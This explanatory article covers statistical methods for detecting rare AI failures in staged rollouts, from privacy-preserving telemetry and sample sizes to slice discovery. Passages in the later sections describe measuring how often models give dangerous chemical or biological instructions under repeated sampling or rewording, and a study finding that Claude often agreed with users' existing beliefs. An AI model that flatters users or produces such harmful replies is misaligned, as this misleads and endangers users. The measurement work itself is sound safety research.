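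The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of a result. Smaller values give more privacy. With ε = 1, either choice can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

If users trust the developer to hold the raw data, the developer can add noise only to the published count. With ε = 1 and one report per user, the standard method changes a count by no more than 3 about 95% of the time, so a count of 20 failures would remain informative.

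*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the model that describes each group in such a system sees only selected public keywords and a noisy group size. *CALLIOPE* (2026) also works from keyword counts, and its guarantee covers the addition or removal of a single document. Someone with 50 conversations in the data therefore gets weaker protection than someone with one. Keywords also lose detail, since "memory" and "session" might describe a forgetful assistant or a question about web programming.

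Randomised response protects people who don't trust the developer with the truth. Each client adds noise before it sends anything. Suppose the company asks every client whether a certain failure occurred this week. With ε = 1, the client sends the true answer with probability e ÷ (1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. A "yes" proves little about any one user, but the company can still estimate the overall rate:

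estimated rate = (share of "yes" − 0.269) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269)

This is the same correction as for a faulty grader, except that the company chose the error rates and knows them exactly. The price is a great deal of random variation. For a rare failure with n reports, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.269 × 0.731) ÷ (0.462 × √n) ≈ 0.96 ÷ √n

With a million clients and no failures, about 268,900 would answer "yes". A failure rate of 0.1% would raise that by only 462, while chance alone typically changes it by about 443. For a rate of 0.1% to be two standard errors above zero, the company needs (2 × 0.96 ÷ 0.001)² reports, or about 3.7 million, and even then the estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time. With truthful answers, the company would need about 4,000 reports.

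The hypothetical assistant has only two million weekly users, so randomised response couldn't reliably detect such a failure even if everyone took part. Raising ε to 3 reduces the requirement to about 220,000 reports, but then a "yes" is 20 times as likely from a user who had the failure as from one who didn't. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, since seven daily answers with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 7. And the client has to recognise the failure, so the method can only measure faults that are already known. It suits common events, such as people using a feature, much better than rare failures in a small canary.

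### Who is missing

The privacy methods apply only to data that the developer is willing and able to analyse. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, so their ChatGPT rates don't measure how often the models misread a contract or a spreadsheet. They also excluded business accounts, people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, employees, temporary chats, and traffic from Codex and the API. People may choose temporary chats for questions they don't want to save. Other companies use the API to build products on OpenAI's models, often with their own instructions and tools. The study could miss a fault that depends on those tools, even if it is common in those products.

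The researchers examined Codex separately, but only with runs by OpenAI's own staff. The figures could be accurate for the traffic the researchers studied but wrong for OpenAI's customers as a whole.

Anthropic's outside studies covered people on its Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. In 2024, Clio didn't support analysis by geography, so it couldn't show that a fault affected only one country. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic from retaining their data.

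These gaps often affect the users whom a failure would harm most. A law firm or a hospital has good reason to refuse data collection, and it may also give an agent access to sensitive files. The developer can ask such customers to run agreed checks on their own systems and send back only the results, or to report failures to a named engineer. Privacy controls may also keep engineers from looking at data the developer already holds. Such controls slowed Anthropic's investigation of degraded answers in 2025.

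### Consent and defaults

A developer can ask users to switch data collection on (opt-in) or collect data unless they switch it off (opt-out). Since many people never change a setting, the default can determine how much data the developer gets. Suppose 10% of the hypothetical canary would switch collection on and another 10% would switch it off, regardless of how they use the assistant. The company would have records from 2,000 users with opt-in, about 10 of whom resume idle sessions, and from 18,000 with opt-out, about 90 of whom do. Those 10 users would produce about two extra complaints a week, and the 90 would produce about 18.

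Even with better coverage, some bias remains because people who refuse may differ from those who don't. If 90% of users send records and 0.1% of those users have a failure, the rate among all users could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%. The upper extreme is very unlikely, but the records alone can't rule it out. Opt-out collection also raises an ethical problem, because someone who never saw the setting hasn't really agreed to anything and may stop trusting the product after learning what it collected.

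The wording of a consent request also affects which records a developer can study. Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* reports that Anthropic decided to ask people on its consumer plans whether it could use their chats to improve its models. For the outside study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to this. Someone might object to a company training models on their work but be happy for it to look for faults. If one setting covers both uses, the developer loses that person's records. It can avoid this by asking about each use separately.

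The developer can also divide the data by sensitivity. Version numbers, error counts and idle times reveal much less than conversations, so more people may agree to share them. If users who share their conversations have about the same error and retry rates as users who share only the basic records, the developer has some reason to think that the conversations are representative. If the rates differ, it knows that the conversations alone would be misleading.

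## How many users and how much time a stage needs

The company behind the hypothetical coding assistant has 20,000 users in its canary. That is enough to find a new kind of failure that affects one user in 5,000, if the company can recognise the failure from a single case. But 20,000 users are far too few to detect the idle-session fault, which raises the share of users who complain in a week from 2.0% to 2.1%. Detecting a slight increase in a familiar problem takes many more users than seeing a new problem once. Some failures also take days or weeks to appear.

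### Seeing a failure once

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

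Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If a developer sees no failures in n cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical studies, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 cases, the exact limit is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. For 20,000 cases, both are about one in 6,700.

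The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use 3/n to classify side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a 300-patient trial had the side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

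The rule also assumes that the developer notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the developer relies on complaints and only a fifth of affected users complain, it needs 3/(0.2p) = 15/p users. For a failure that affects one user in 10,000, that is 150,000 users instead of 30,000.

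### Many requests from one person

One person's requests usually come from the same device, in the same language and about the same project. If a fault depends on the operating system, it may affect all of someone's requests or none of them. For such a fault, a canary of 20,000 users who each send 50 requests provides only 20,000 independent cases, even though it produces a million requests. If no request fails, the company can conclude from the rule of three only that the fault affects fewer than about one user in 6,700. Treating all the requests as independent would give a limit of three failures per million requests.

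Requests from one person are often related without being identical. As a rough guide, if each user sends m requests,

independent cases ≈ requests ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of requests from the same user. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if a user's requests all succeed or all fail. With ρ = 0.1, the million requests give about as much information as 170,000 independent ones.

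Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* describes a trial that assigned whole medical practices, with an estimated 750 children each, to one of two treatments. The researchers assumed a correlation of only 0.03 within each practice. By the formula above, 750 children in one practice then provide about as much information as 32 unrelated children, and the trial needed 155 practices for each treatment.

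The safest choice is to count whatever the developer assigned to a version. In Netflix's canary tests, for example, this is the device (*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments*, 2022). After a full release, a developer can also avoid most of the problem by sampling requests at random from all its users, since few will come from the same person.

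### Noticing a small increase

The rule of three is most useful for failures that never happen under the old version. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that might harm the liver. If none of the 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size.

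The coding assistant has the same difficulty, because 2% of users complain in a normal week. The company expects 420 complaints from the canary and 400 from the control group. Chance alone typically changes the difference by

√[20,000 × (0.021 × 0.979 + 0.020 × 0.980)] ≈ 28

A difference of about 55 complaints would be needed for significance on a standard test, and the company has only about an 11% chance of seeing one that large in a given week. There is about a 24% chance that the canary will produce fewer complaints than the control group, despite the fault.

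To find out how many users it needs, the company first chooses how often it can tolerate each kind of mistake. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, counting differences in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% "power"). If p₁ and p₂ are the complaint rates under the old and new versions, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

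The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the desired power. For 2.0% and 2.1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0402 ÷ 0.001², or about 315,000 users per group. The canary group alone would need almost 16% of the assistant's users, and about 1,575 people in it would encounter the fault.

The company can reduce this by using everyone still on the old version as the control group, which exposes nobody else to the fault. The canary then needs about 176,000 users. The company can also use regression adjustment to account for differences known before the test, such as how often each person complained last month. This shortened the Netflix canary test in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models*, but it helps little when past behaviour doesn't predict well who will complain. A test on only the people who resume idle sessions would need far fewer users, but the company would have to think of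 running it.

Running a stage longer is less effective than it looks. Sixteen weeks of data from 20,000 users would give the company 320,000 weekly observations per group, just over the number it needs, but they would all come from the same 20,000 people, and someone who complained last week is probably more likely than others to complain again.

For rare failures, the formula implies that each group needs about 24/p cases to detect that the rate has doubled, where p is the old rate. That is eight times as many as it takes to see the failure once.

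| Old failure rate | Cases needed to see it once (95% chance) | Cases per group needed to detect a doubling (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 235 million |

### OpenAI's limit for new kinds of failure

A developer may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour from one bad reply, since it could be an isolated mistake. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4's conversations would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They then calculated how common a new kind would have to be to appear that often almost certainly.

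Ten expected occurrences are not enough, because a sample that should contain ten on average has a 46% chance of containing fewer. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an expected number of about 15.7. The researchers also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance for each, which raises the required expected number to 20. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the limit is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286%.

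| Requirement for a sample of 700,000 | Expected occurrences needed | Lowest rate the developer can expect to detect, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One kind appears at least once | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| One kind appears at least 10 times | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| Each of up to 10 kinds appears at least 10 times | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The weak point is the assumption that the audit notices every kind of failure that appears ten times. If it reliably noticed a new kind only after 50 occurrences, the limit would rise to about 10 per 100,000. Even the lower limit could allow a great deal of harm in a large service. At a billion replies a day, a kind of failure with a rate just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

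### Checking the results every day

The calculations for the coding assistant assume that the company looks at the results once, after collecting all the data. But engineers want to check every day so they can stop a bad release early. Each check is another opportunity for a random difference to look significant. If a team tests the data collected so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm for a harmless version is about 19% instead of 5%.

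*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) demonstrates the problem with 1,000 simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero. Running a conventional test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, raised the chance of a false positive far above 5%. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, kept it below 5%.

A developer can build a sequential test from a series of imaginary bets that the new version is worse. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 whenever a complaint comes from the canary and by 2/3 whenever one comes from the control group. If the two groups are equally large and the versions equally good, the next complaint is as likely to come from one group as from the other. The two multipliers average 1, so the stake then doesn't grow on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake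 ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. *AdapBench* (2026), which uses this kind of test to shorten measurements of software speed, gives the general rule of stopping when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

If a new version doubled the complaints in its group, two-thirds of all complaints would come from the canary. The stake would typically reach 20 after 50 to 60 complaints, which the coding assistant would receive in about eight hours. The idle-session fault is much harder to detect, because only 51.2% of complaints come from the canary. The stake would shrink if the bets were as large as those used to detect a doubling. Bets of the right size would change the stake by about 2.4% at a time, and the stake would reach 20 after roughly 10,000 complaints, or 12 weeks. Since the company doesn't know how bad a fault will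 be, it can divide the stake among bets of several sizes.

Netflix's canary system used conventional statistical tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them several times during an experiment to try to catch faults sooner (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*). Netflix therefore adopted sequential tests, which let developers check the results after every new observation while still limiting false alarms.

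It also compares the whole distribution of a measure, not just the average. For example, Netflix records "play delay", the time between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average unchanged but make very long delays more common, and those delays matter most to people whose connections are already slow. However, comparing all lengths of delay at once makes rare problems harder to detect. In a simple version that checks the data once, with 20,000 devices per group, the margin of error is about two percentage points at every length of delay, so a problem that affects 0.1% of devices could easily go undetected.

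A basic sequential test also stops only when it finds evidence of harm, so it has no natural end if the new version is harmless. Lindon and colleagues added a second rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. The developer chooses that threshold, which also sets the maximum number of observations and makes it possible to plan the stage.

If a developer can commit to a schedule, it can use a group sequential design, which sets a stricter standard for each of a fixed number of looks at the data. For five evenly spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. The usual calculation assumes that each new batch of data is independent of the last. But *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures on online platforms are strongly correlated from day to day, so developers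 have to adjust the thresholds. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a more flexible approach. At each look, the developer calculates the probability that the planned final test would find a difference if the rest of the data came from a harmless version, and stops if that probability is high enough.

### Soak periods

Adding users can't make up for a short test when a failure develops slowly. A program that gradually runs out of memory may work normally on every device for the first nine days. A week of testing would miss the failure even on a million devices, while two weeks on a few hundred might reveal it. The soak period has to be long enough for the slowest failure the developer wants to catch to appear, with extra time for users to join and reports to arrive.

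Suppose the company admits 2,000 users to the canary each morning for ten days and ends the stage on the evening of day 14. If a fault appears after ten days of use, only the users from the first five mornings will have had the new version long enough to encounter it. If none of those 10,000 people does, the limit from the rule of three is one in 3,300, twice the limit for all 20,000. If the stage had ended on day 9, it would have provided no evidence about this fault.

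Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, explain why partial results can mislead. Analysts usually count a user whose outcome hasn't arrived yet as a zero, and a new version can change when an outcome happens as well as whether it happens. For example, a more prominent feedback button might bring complaints in sooner without increasing their number, so the canary would look worse in the first week and no different by the fourth. A fault that delays complaints would make the canary look better at first.

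A sequential test doesn't remove this problem. It can give a valid estimate of the difference so far, but the difference may later change. Lindon and Kallus therefore suggest that, in many cases, developers should continue until they have observed every user for a period chosen in advance. Their method also doesn't assume that people who joined early are representative of those who joined later, since promotions, seasons and new products change the conditions.

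OpenAI's search for new failures in GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21 after release. This avoided the unusual first week, but a failure that takes a month of use to develop would not have appeared in the sample.

### Why the control group must run at the same time

Suppose the company had no control group and compared its canary with last week's figures. If a holiday raised the normal complaint rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, a canary group of 20,000 would produce 40 extra complaints, twice as many as the idle-session fault causes. Adding users wouldn't help, because the holiday would affect them too. With a control group in the same week, the company would expect about 440 complaints from the old version and 460 from the new one, with the fault accounting for the difference.

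Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate in ChatGPT varied more under a single model than between one model and the next, but the quarter of failures that varied most did so more between models. A before-and-after comparison may therefore reveal a large change but is unreliable for a small one.

Older data can still supplement current data. The painkiller study compared its 1,250 patients with a similar number treated during the same period, and added 10,000 from another period to increase its statistical power. A developer can do the same if it checks that the old and current control groups have similar rates.

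The control group should also start fresh when the canary does. If the company restarts the servers that run the new version but leaves the old version running for weeks, a slow memory fault will have had more time to develop in the old version. The new version may then look better only because of the restart.

### Failures too rare for any stage

If each of the coding assistant's two million users holds five conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations happens about once a week across the whole service. The 1% canary covers 100,000 conversations a week, so the company would have to wait 300 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the failure is serious enough to matter at that rate, the company needs a way to estimate its probability without waiting for it to occur.

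A language model can answer the same message in different ways, so a message that gets a safe reply today may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the message's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of messages is usually higher when the set is larger, and they found that it often grows in a regular way.

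To make a forecast, they measure the elicitation probability p of each message in a small test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to a larger number of messages. In an invented example, the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance.

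| Number of messages | Highest chance of a harmful reply to any one message |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models with messages that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some errors must have been much larger than that. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors are the most dangerous because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

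In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful text or keyword, because they could calculate it without generating many replies. That measurement misses replies that give the same dangerous instructions in a different way. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 complete replies per message and counted those that contained a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

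Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a cheaper way to measure harmful replies in general. They alter a model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They sample replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability of the reply from the unsafe version

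The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful reply. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe version to produce each one. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful replies.

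The researchers tried this on five fairly small open-weight models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also showed that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

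Small changes in wording had large effects on the chance of a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk of a topic from one message about it. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to accurately forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting what new users will ask, because they split the requests at random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same questions.

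Their method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors often lack. They tested only single messages and models that don't reason before answering, and relied on a grader to recognise harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid needing the weights by searching for worse and worse replies in steps. If each step keeps the worst tenth of the replies, three steps reach the worst one in a thousand. They used as few as 200 replies per estimate to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce excessively long answers. They warn that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use, because they generate the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary.

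Forecasts from real messages have a similar limit. Jones and colleagues assumed that future messages would resemble those in the test set, but people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users find new tasks for it. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 messages to a billion is a jump of six. A developer could refresh the forecast with messages from each stage but would still have to reproduce the conditions under which people sent them, including any idle hour.

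## Finding the subset of users or environments that fails

Across the hypothetical assistant's whole canary, the idle-session fault adds about 20 complaints to the usual 400 a week, an increase that could easily be due to chance. But among the 100 canary users who resume a session after an idle hour, the company can expect 22 complaints, compared with 2 among the 100 such users in the control group. The hard part is finding this group of users, since the fault is obvious once the company looks at them separately.

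### What a search costs

If the company already suspects idle sessions, it can apply the earlier sample-size formula to those users alone, with complaint rates of 2% and 22%:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.20² ≈ 38 users per group

Only 0.5% of users resume idle sessions, so each group needs about 7,500 users before slicing. Without slicing, it would need 315,000.

A company that doesn't already suspect a particular slice has to test many. Ten attributes with ten values each give 100 slices, and combining the attributes in pairs gives another 4,500. If the company tests 1,000 slices of a harmless version and flags every slice with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will look faulty by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, so a slice needs a p-value below 0.00005 to be flagged. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 4.06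 and the number of users needed to about 115.

| Search | Users per group within the slice | Users per group before slicing |
|---|---|---|
| No slicing | – | 315,000 |
| One slice, chosen in advance | 38 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 slices | 115 | 23,000 |
| 1 million slices | 189 | 38,000 |

A wide search is practical when the fault is severe within its slice, because searching a million slices instead of 1,000 requires only about 65% more users.

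These figures are normal approximations, which are unreliable when the expected counts are small. With 38 users, the control group should produce less than one complaint. An exact test on groups of that size would detect the fault about 70% of the time instead of the intended 80%. The actual canary has 100 affected users. With that many, and after correcting for 1,000 slices, the company has about a 65% chance of finding the fault in one week, compared with 11% from the overall complaint count.

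The slice doesn't have to be exact. Suppose 2% of users resume a session after ten idle minutes, and a quarter of them have waited the full hour. If the company slices at ten minutes, the complaint rate within the slice rises from 2% to 7%, and the company needs about 13,300 users per group before slicing, compared with 7,500 for an exact slice and 315,000 without slicing.

### Checking a slice on new data

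The worst slice found in a search usually looks worse than it is, because the search tends to select slices whose error rates were raised by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, showed this with Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents. They divided the questions into two sets, searched one for attributes associated with errors, and checked the results on the other. For one attribute, error rates differed by 36 percentage points in the first set but only 5 in the second.

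The attribute's p-value in the first set was 0.008, which looks convincing by itself. After adjustment for all 34 attributes in the search, it was 0.28. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r that satisfies

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r ÷ number of slices

It then accepts every slice up to that rank. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings below q. With 1,000 slices and q = 10%, a single faulty slice needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, but if there are ten, the tenth needs only 0.001. This suits a developer who would rather investigate a few false leads than miss a fault.

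Repantis and colleagues also tried their own procedure, which sets the threshold by randomly shuffling the attributes among the questions. When they simulated LongBench results with no real patterns, their procedure confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. Developers therefore have little reason to replace Benjamini–Hochberg.

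A system may still fail more often on an unconfirmed slice than elsewhere. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, the researchers' procedure had an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern only when the error rates differed by roughly 36 to 47 percentage points.

In a staged deployment, people who join at the next stage can provide the second set of data. The company would write down the suspected subset and the measure before looking at their records, then run a single test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But if the suspected fault could cause serious harm, the company should try to reproduce it on its own machines rather than confirm it by exposing more users.

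### Ranking recorded attributes

Engineers have long searched crash records for slices of this kind. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, recorded thousands of small facts about each run of a program, such as whether a function had returned a negative number. They call each fact a predicate. To find the ones connected with failure, they calculate

increase = failure rate when the predicate is true − failure rate whenever the program checks it

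In the canary, 22% of users who resume idle sessions complain, compared with 2.1% of all users whose idle time the software checks.

The subtraction removes facts that are only consequences of an earlier problem. The new harness clears the model's old reasoning more than once in every resumed session, so sessions with repeated clearing also have a 22% complaint rate. But if the software counts clearings only in resumed sessions, the baseline, which is the complaint rate across all sessions where it counts them, is also 22%, and the increase is zero. The method therefore points to the idle hour, where the problem starts. If the company also counts clearings in the control group, where the count never exceeds one, the baseline falls to 12% and repeated clearing shows an increase of 10 points.

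The algorithm discards every predicate whose increase isn't clearly above zero. It ranks the rest by a score that rewards both a large increase and a large number of failures:

importance = 2 ÷ [1 ÷ increase + log(all failures) ÷ log(failures with the predicate)]

It then takes the top predicate, removes every run in which that predicate was true, and ranks the remaining predicates again. This lets a rarer fault reach the top after the most common one is removed.

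For Rhythmbox, a music player, the algorithm reduced 857,384 predicates to 15. These helped the researchers find two previously unknown bugs, each after several hours' work. Across their experiments, they needed 10 to 40 failing runs to identify a bug. An AI developer may need more, because the researchers knew which runs had crashed or given the wrong output, and user complaints don't reliably identify failures. In the coding assistant's canary, for example, about 400 of the 420 complaints have nothing to do with the new fault.

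Liblit and colleagues describe two common kinds of misleading predicates. The first kind accompanies many different bugs. In one program, for example, long command lines were associated with more crashes because each extra option was another chance to trigger a bug. Session length may mislead an AI developer in the same way, since a long session has more opportunities for every kind of failure. The second kind covers only a special case of one bug. If the company finds that complaints are most common after idle sessions on Linux laptops, its engineers may waste days looking for a fault in the Linux client.

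### Automated slice discovery

Ranking works only if the developer has recorded the right attribute. *BehaviorBox* explains that early automated searches depended on recorded attributes, and that later methods try to find groups in the data itself. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two requirements for a slice. Its error rate must exceed the overall rate by a chosen margin, and its members must be similar enough for a person to see what they share. Without the second requirement, a program could return all the errors as one slice.

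*CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first identify named concepts in an input and then base their answer on those concepts. It finds the concepts that contribute most to errors, groups the errors by their scores on those concepts, and names the concepts most responsible for each group. A general chat model has no such list of concepts, so its developer would need another way to represent each conversation.

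Developers can use embeddings to group similar conversations, but the groups can reflect topic when the cause of the failure lies elsewhere. *AIA²* (2026) points out that grouping by content ignores the model's behaviour, while grouping by the model's predictions mixes unrelated inputs, so it combines the numbers representing both into one list before grouping. Even this wouldn't reveal the idle-session fault unless the text or the behaviour showed some sign of the break. The developer can add recorded facts, such as idle time and server type, to the same list.

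People can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software chose errors and an annotator judged whether they belonged to the same slice. On several slices in a toxic-comment detection test, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. But people had defined those slices beforehand, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Most work on slice discovery has been on image classification and a few narrow language tasks, where each answer is easy to mark right or wrong, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes.

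### Clustering conversations

When no recorded attribute identifies the failing subset, a developer can group written descriptions of what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

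A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for severity and described the relevant behaviour of Claude and the user. The researchers then clustered the descriptions with Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without reading them. They obtained 132 cluster descriptions from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common pattern was Claude agreeing with what the user already believed. Outright invention was rare, so a developer who tested only for invented facts would have missed most of the problem.

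Clusters can mislead too. The researchers searched for users who treated Claude as an authority, but one of the clusters contained people who ordered Claude to call them "Master". The classifier had detected a hierarchy but reversed its direction. Some summaries also didn't quite match the conversations. Liblit and colleagues discuss older work on crash reports in which one cause was sometimes split across several clusters, which made it look less important than it was.

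A large cluster may reflect a popular activity rather than a new fault, so the developer should compare the number of conversations in each cluster between the canary and control groups. Suppose 10 of the coding assistant's usual 400 complaints call it forgetful, and so do all 20 extra complaints in the canary group. The cluster then has 30 complaints from the canary group and 10 from the control group, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The difference would remain significant after correcting for 20 clusters, but not for 100. If it is significant, the developer can look up the recorded attributes of the 30 complaints and might find that most followed an idle hour.

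### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. They overlapped in August and September 2025, and each affected a different subset of users or environments. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect | Dates |
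|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Claude Sonnet 4, mostly on Anthropic's own service | Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs and got worse answers | Began 5 August; fix deployed 4 September and on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Google's TPU chips, only on Anthropic's own service | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
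| Compiler bug | Claude Haiku 3.5 on TPU chips, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | Began 25–26 August; rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's.

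The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround after fixing what they thought was the underlying problem. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

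Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and releases them to small canary groups first. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and also because the evaluations were too noisy. Suppose accuracy is 25 percentage points lower on requests sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, chance alone typically changes the score by about 1.3 points. If 16% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 4 points, which such a test could probably detect, but only if its questions went through the live routing system. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

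Anthropic doesn't explain exactly why its canaries missed the faults. A canary can't reveal bad answers if the developer's evaluations don't distinguish them from good ones. A canary run in early August also couldn't have shown the effect of the 29 August load-balancing change. Routing changes need their own canary, even if the model and its software stay the same.

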